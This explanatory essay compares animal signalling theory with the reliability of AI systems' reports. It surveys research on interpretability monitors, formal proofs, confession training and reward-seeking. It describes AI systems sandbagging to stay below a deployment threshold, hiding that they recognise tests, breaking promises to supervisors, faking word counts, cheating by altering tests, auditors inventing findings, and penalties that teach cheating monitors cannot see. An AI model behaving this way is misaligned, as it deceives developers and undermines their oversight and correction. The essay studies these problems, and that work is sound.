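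Interest in such tools has grown because a system's written reasoning may be revealing less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a research team at the AI company Anthropic found the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude systems at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a report by OpenAI, another AI company, that its GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier system's.

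*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating activations into ordinary language. The tool is built from two copies of the AI system under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

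In tests on three Claude systems, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the system had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. A developer would want to detect this kind of discrepancy between internal state and report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods.

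The comparison with a stag's roar is still imperfect. The length of a stag's vocal tract fixes the spacing of his formants through a simple physical law. An AI system's activations are also physically connected to its output, but a human needs them translated into words, and the translation depends on what the translator has learned. The translator's training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the activations while misleading a human reader.

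Other methods have similar weaknesses. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that probes, simple classifiers that look for a concept in a system's activations, detect correlations rather than causes. A probe could therefore respond to something that usually accompanies false reports and miss a false report without it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts a system represents partway through its computation. The improved version mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings, and also filters out spurious words.

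Activations are also closer to a cue than to a signal, because they inform a human reader but did not develop for that purpose. Similarly, a squirrel can learn a rattlesnake's temperature from its click rate because rattling did not evolve to hide it. Activations may become less reliable as cues if developers train a system on what the readings reveal. Even a perfect reading would show only what the system represents as true. If the system has overlooked a fault, its activations will agree with its mistaken report.

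According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI systems, likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

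A tool can be useful before it reaches that standard. Suppose that 20% of reports are false, and that a monitor flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Without the monitor, the developer should check every report. With it, 22% of reports are flagged, and only about 2.6% of the rest are false. This is below the 10% threshold, so the developer needs to check only the flagged reports. But if an undetected fault would waste 1,000 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the developer should check every report.

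### Claims that a machine can check

Lachmann and colleagues predicted that signals that take little effort to produce can stay honest where receivers can verify them. In the software example, if a check took one minute instead of one hour, it would be worth making whenever more than about one report in 600 was false. The developer would then catch nearly all false reports, and the system would gain almost nothing by making them.

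Formal proofs come close to this for some claims. A proof can show that a program behaves correctly on every input of a given kind, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs it runs. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the developer has to trust the checker but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying the operating-system core seL4 took 20 person-years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project converted existing tests into precise statements for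 Claude to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and a proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions ran to about 600,000. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

No developer could read proofs of that length, but a proof checker makes this unnecessary. The signal resembles the toy model of Lachmann and colleagues, in which an animal could claim any quality up to its own but died if it claimed more. Honest signalling takes effort here, since the system has to find the proof, but this effort is not what deters cheating. If the checker is sound, no amount of effort can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

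A proof may establish much less than the developer wants to know. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 specified starting points in the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, but not that its output will be correct.

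Proofs can also show that a program does what it is meant to do, if someone has stated that purpose precisely. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method conforms to the method's published standard. Most new software has no such standard. If the AI system writes both the statement to be proved and the proof, the developer still has to check that the statement correctly describes the program's purpose.

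The work needed to check a mathematical proof can vary greatly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months of painstaking work to verify. Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a 13-million-line version that a computer can check. Although this version is much longer, a reader can rely on it after checking little more than the statement of the theorem and the soundness of the checker.

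Many claims in a software report cannot be checked quickly. The system might report that the code will be easy to maintain, that its design is the best of those it considered, or that users will understand it. Testing such a claim could take months. A check that would take more time than the fault would waste is never worth making, even if every report is false. The developer must then judge the claim by other evidence, as a peahen must when she cannot inspect a male's genes.

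### Rewarding the admission

Another way to make a signal honest is to reward the signaller for accuracy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the system answers a request, it is told to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate AI system scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

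In the software example, the system might write code that passes the tests without doing what the developer asked. It would keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting what it did. Animals that honestly signal weakness don't get both rewards. An honest weak wasp may avoid some bites, but she does not also get the winner's share.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the system should not deceive the second scorer too. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of success, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the first scorer. The trick earns more reward, but once the system has used it, an honest confession is easy to write and verify because the system can point to the trick. If the second scorer accepted 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials, confessing would earn more than lying,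 but not if it accepted 95% of false denials. The method therefore needs a scorer that accepts true admissions more often than false denials, though it need not catch every lie.

OpenAI tested this reasoning by training a system with a weak scorer for both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the scorer was bad at counting. The system learned to label its sentences with the required word counts even when those counts were wrong. As training continued, the scorer became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the system eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

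Across a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the system broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of the violations, and if it had misbehaved in a fifth, 22%. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed cases to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the system did not notice its own mistake. Such errors are not deceptive, but they can still mislead a developer who relies on the report.

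Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the system had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained system was much more likely to list a specific failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The reports clearly improved, but this may reflect greater thoroughness more than greater honesty. A stronger test would use situations in which an untrained system lies in its confession, and measure whether training stops the lies.

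One result seemed to get worse after training. It came from a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the system learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained system often admitted that it had given wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but the reason matters to developers because they would respond very differently to a system that chose not to answer the questions correctly than to one that could not.

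Barak and colleagues point out that a confession can also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even if the system answers truthfully about the instructions on its list. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the system's written reasoning, although confessions sometimes improved the result. Some of those comparisons measured the influence of hints or biases, which confessions were not designed to report. OpenAI trained the confessions on a small scale and presents them as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

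### When both sides want the same thing

Signals can be honest without costs, checks or rewards for accuracy if the signaller and receiver have the same interests. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, give an example in which the human is the signaller and the machine is the receiver. The machine does not know some of the human's preferences, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. The human reveals some of these by choosing between recipes, and the machine uses the choices to estimate how much the human would like a new one. It can then make the new recipe, keep to the old one, or defer to the human, who may allow the change or switch the machine off.

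The machine's payoff is the human's satisfaction. If the human would get 10 from one recipe and 4 from another, a truthful message leads the machine towards the first recipe, and a lie can only lead it towards the second. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an honest message is therefore the human's best choice. They note that if human choices contain random errors, a misleading message can be best on a particular occasion. They expect honesty to do better over repeated interactions but leave the proof to later work.

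The same shared interest can give the machine a reason not to disable its off-switch. In a simplified case, the machine estimates that a new recipe has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while the old recipe is worth 0. Making the new recipe is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because the human will stop the bad outcome. If the human chooses wrongly a fifth of the time, deferring is still worth 4.

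If the machine is instead certain that the new recipe is worth 10, it should not defer, because acting immediately gives 10 and deferring to the same error-prone human gives only 8. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 imperfect choices. Machines that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

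The honesty result would apply to the software report if the AI system's payoff were exactly the developer's satisfaction, because the system would then have no reason to report tests it had not run. But the game assumes this shared interest, and training can fail to produce it. In the word-count experiment, the system earned reward for false labels that were useless to the person who wanted the letter. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The system and the developer share an interest only when the program works, much as a parent and chick agree about food only when the chick is needy.

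Researchers could measure the effect of such a conflict by having a language model play a signalling game against people who learn from its past signals. If the two sides reach a hybrid equilibrium like the one in the begging game, raising the signal's cost should make receivers believe it more often without making the signaller more honest. A model that is honest because of its training should seldom lie, even when receivers believe everything. A model that imitates human writing might lie more when the instructions describe a poker game than a medical report, even if the payoffs are identical.

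The payoffs in such an experiment would need to affect the system's behaviour. Points described in an instruction are not the rewards that shaped that behaviour in training, and a language model may have learned to answer honestly, or to play games well, regardless of the points offered. Researchers could address this by training the system on the game's payoffs and then checking whether its honesty changes in tasks such as reporting on software.

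## Where the assumptions of the biological models fail for AI

The biological models assume that signals evolve by natural selection. A chick that begs well leaves more descendants, whatever the effect on its parents. An AI system's reports are instead shaped by grades in training, and the people who rely on the reports, such as developers, can design the grading to reward accurate reports and penalise false ones. A stag has no such control over what makes a rival's roar successful.

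Much of the mathematics of selection still applies. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average value of a trait. If z is the trait, w is fitness and bars mark averages, its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

The covariance in the Price equation is positive when individuals with more of a trait tend to be fitter, so a trait can spread without causing their success. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats the equation as common to natural selection and machine learning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for training that resemble the replicator dynamics. A system's possible answers gain probability at one another's expense, as strategies do with shares of a population.

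Suppose a system writes programs and reports on them, using a confident tone in half of the reports. The program works in 60% of cases when the report is confident and 40% when it is hesitant. If a round of training makes successful outputs 1.5 times as common relative to failures, the share of confident reports rises from 50% to 52%, even though the grader scores only the program. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this effect in a small simulated system with a trait that correlated with success but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely.

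Developers can use selection to promote honesty. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained systems on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, rewarding traits that included truthfulness. The improvements extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. But a grader's designers do not fully control what it selects for. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when one AI system judges another, the judge's traits can pass to the second system through the scores.

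### Pleasing the grader

An AI system can earn high grades by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two strategies look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking and tries to distinguish it from the first. The paper is by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

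In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning reward by actions that the designers did not intend. An AI system that spun in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A system that considers faking its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

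In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers trained two copies of a system on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the system's users, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Naming a second authority matters because a system that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

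Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, whether the other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

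They then tested honesty by requiring the system to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. This time the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
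| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it received any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. The large gap therefore arose mainly because documents about a grader that rewarded honesty made it more honest. This is encouraging if developers can build a grader that reliably rewards honesty. But a developer who reads such a system's report relies on a signal that training shaped for a different receiver, the grader.

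The method also detected a difference between systems with known histories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two systems on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one system and 33 for its original version. For the other system, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

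The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is openly documented and has saved versions from before and after a similar kind of training. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new system could simply reflect a poor set-up. Olmo's training may also have done less to encourage learning about graders.

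Differences in training may matter a great deal. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and supports this with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

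A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.01. With one kind of task, a habit specialised to that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both grow in all 1,000 steps, so a general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer. With ten kinds of task, each specialised habit grows in only 100 steps, by a factor of 2.7, while the general strategy grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times as common as each specialised habit. The calculation assumes that pleasing the grader earns as much reward as a specialised habit does and that nothing learned on one task helps with another. An honest habit of solving problems properly could also work in every setting, in which case more varied training should favour it too.

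### Copies and rarity

In the hybrid equilibrium, deception stays limited because receivers respond less as lies become more common. In AI training, the grader often stays the same. If it accepts half of all false reports, a false report has the same expected reward whether 1% or all of the reports are false. Parents can stop answering begging, but a fixed grader keeps rewarding lies at the same rate until the developers notice the problem and change it.

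A behaviour may even benefit from being common, because the grader can reward only what the system tries during training and has more opportunities to reward what it tries often. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer dynamics" and examines how a system's tendencies before training affect the outcome.

Bluffing mantis shrimps rely on the same rivals believing them, so each additional bluffer makes bluffing less useful to the others. After training, thousands of copies of one AI system may work for different people. A copy loses nothing when someone discovers that another copy has lied, and it does not gain more descendants by misleading a developer. Discovered lies change the system's behaviour only if developers use them in later training or instructions.

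Copies of an AI system can also fail together. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of false reports. If they miss them independently, only 0.1% get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one system and all miss the same reports, 10% get through, as many as with a single reviewer. Biologists can often treat a population in which every animal occasionally lies like one in which a few animals always do. With copies, it also matters whether they lie in the same circumstances, because if they do, thousands of people could receive the same false report at once.

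Copies of an AI system can share a disposition without sharing a goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeking system may care only about the reward for its current actions. Two copies would then have no general reason to cover for each other, although they might make the same mistakes.

The threshold rule uses the share of reports that are false, which is enough only if false reports are equally common among important and unimportant tasks. Suppose a system sends a developer 1,000 reports, each about a different task, and ten are false. An undetected fault wastes 10 hours in 990 of the tasks and 5,000 hours in the other ten. Checking a report takes one hour. If the false reports are spread at random, accepting everything unchecked wastes 599 hours on average, while checking everything takes 1,000 hours. But if the false reports are about the ten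 most important tasks, accepting everything wastes 50,000 hours, even though the share of false reports is still 1%.

A random sample may not reveal the difference. If the developer checks 50 of the 1,000 reports, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the ten false ones. It is better to apply the threshold rule separately to each kind of task. For the ten important tasks, checking is worthwhile if more than one report in 5,000 is false, and checking all ten would take only ten hours. This works only if the developer can recognise the important tasks in advance and check them. Important tasks may also be the hardest, so the system may be more likely to fail at them and the developer less able to tell.

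### Faults that nobody finds

A bird that eats a bitter worm tastes the bitterness at once, but a developer who accepts a false report from an AI may never run into the fault, or may run into it a year later and blame something else. Animals don't always notice deception either, but selection can still act on them, because those that respond badly leave fewer young. Selection will not adjust people's trust in AI reports in any useful time, so that trust depends on what people discover about the reports' accuracy.

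Suppose 20 of 100 reports are false and the developer eventually discovers five of them. The system appears to be wrong 5% of the time, which is below the 10% threshold in the earlier example, where a check takes one hour and a fault loses ten. The developer therefore accepts every report and loses two hours per report on average, although checking each report would have taken only one.

Missing feedback matters even more during training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a system to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. Suppose that a system gives ten crude false reports and ten subtle ones, and that a monitor catches half of the crude ones and a tenth of the subtle ones. If each round of penalties removes those same proportions of the remaining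 crude and subtle reports, five rounds reduce the 20 false reports to about six, but the share that the monitor catches falls from 30% to 12%.

Systems that recognise tests create a similar problem. The occasional challenges that Dawkins and Guilford describe work on animals partly because they are real, and the bird that attacks can take the food. A developer's test may be artificial, and a system may respond to signs of this. OpenAI reports that AI systems' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. For example, a system might give false reports on 5% of ordinary tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in a test it recognised. If it recognised 80% of tests, developers would measure a rate of only 1%.

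Test recognition also affects attempts to measure reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a system that had to choose between users' preferences and a grader's. It chose the users', reasoning that graders would reward this. Partly for this reason, they taught systems about the grader through training documents instead of stating its preferences in the test. They expect this approach to become less reliable if future systems recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

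Checking also becomes harder as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. A strong wasp can expose a weak one by fighting her, but a programmer may be unable to find a subtle fault in code beyond their own ability. Proof checkers avoid this difficulty for precisely stated claims. For other claims, developers increasingly use AI auditors, which are also signallers.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training AI auditors to question other AI systems and find hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings were, or on whether the auditor identified the hidden behaviour, auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewards worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same system. The researchers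 also had to include systems with nothing to find, so that auditors did not learn to report problems in every system. The resulting auditor matched a much larger one on the researchers' overall measure and seldom raised false alarms. But the researchers could score it because they had planted the behaviours themselves, and nobody has a complete list of what an auditor should find in a new system.

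### What people can do that animals cannot

A developer can test an AI system's reports in a way that a stag cannot test a rival's roar, by running 3,000 copies of the system on the same kind of task. No copy needs to remember the other trials. If all 3,000 reports are true, the rate of false reports on that kind of task is probably below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no false reports. This assumes that the trials are independent, that the developer can recognise a false report, and that the system behaves the same way in ordinary use.

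Developers can also change one influence on a system while holding the others nearly constant. Tibbetts and Izzo came close to this when they painted wasps' faces and altered their hormones separately, but the wasps still differed in many other ways. Højmark and colleagues trained identical copies of a system on opposite documents, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the documents, the training or chance. Such experiments can test what a system's honesty depends on, which is harder to learn from a record of its true and false reports.

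Humans can monitor an AI system's internal activity, which gives them evidence that an animal never has about its rival. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which such monitoring detected signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the instructions did not mention grading and the system did not write about it. Humans can also reward an AI system for confessing, whereas an animal cannot arrange for its rival to benefit from admitting a bluff.

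The largest advantage is that developers can retrain a system that gives false reports, whereas a sparrow can attack a cheat but cannot make it honest. Penalties alone, however, may produce the subtle cheating described above. Hu and colleagues tried another approach, which has no parallel in animal signalling. When a monitor detected cheating during training, they confined what the system learned from that episode to a separate set of its parameters, which they removed after training. This could prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, while still letting the system learn the intended task. They have tested it only on small systems with simple monitors.

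These methods work only if people use them. A company that gains customers by releasing a system quickly may run fewer trials, and it may have little reason to retrain a system whose users are satisfied with its false reports.

### Will selection favour deception?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies and armed forces build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and replace those that perform badly. Hendrycks expects that if competition pushes them to adopt whatever works best, systems that deceive people and gain power will spread, even if no developer wants this. This selection happens through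 people's choices about which systems to keep and copy, as well as through the grades given in training.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Breeders have made dogs more docile by choosing which ones reproduce, and developers can likewise select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems, because intelligent buyers and developers do the selecting. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

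The comparison with domestication is persuasive for traits that people can observe, such as whether a dog bites. If a buyer cannot tell an accurate report from a false but convincing one, the two sell equally well, and the false one may be cheaper to produce. Selection by intelligent people then offers much less protection. Hendrycks's conclusion, on the other hand, requires both competition and a net benefit from deception, meaning that deception improves a system's chances of spreading even after accounting for the lies that people discover. How many lies they discover varies greatly between tasks.

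Later work focuses on the motives that training might produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also expect related motives, and that these carry different risks. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about later ones. On that view, the good behaviour of existing systems is weak evidence about systems that are trained much more and are harder to check.

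Christopher Summerfield and colleagues doubt that researchers are interpreting AI behaviour correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly pursue its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace, who led the training of a chimpanzee named Nim, concluded from films that many of its signs imitated those its teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming likewise attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

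The functional definition of deception avoids part of this criticism because it makes no claim about intentions. If a system reports tests that it never ran, the developer has received a false report, whatever the cause. But the definition also requires the signaller to benefit from the receiver's mistake. To show that an AI system benefits, researchers need evidence that training rewarded such reports, which a single transcript cannot provide.

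The o3 experiment meets some of these standards. It compared opposite conditions in about 300 trials each and included control authorities, and its main result doesn't depend on interpreting what the system wrote. Højmark and colleagues also published passages where the system reasons about its grader, but they say they chose these by hand. The broader claim that training makes systems seek reward needs the same experiment on several more training runs, especially after the negative result with Olmo.
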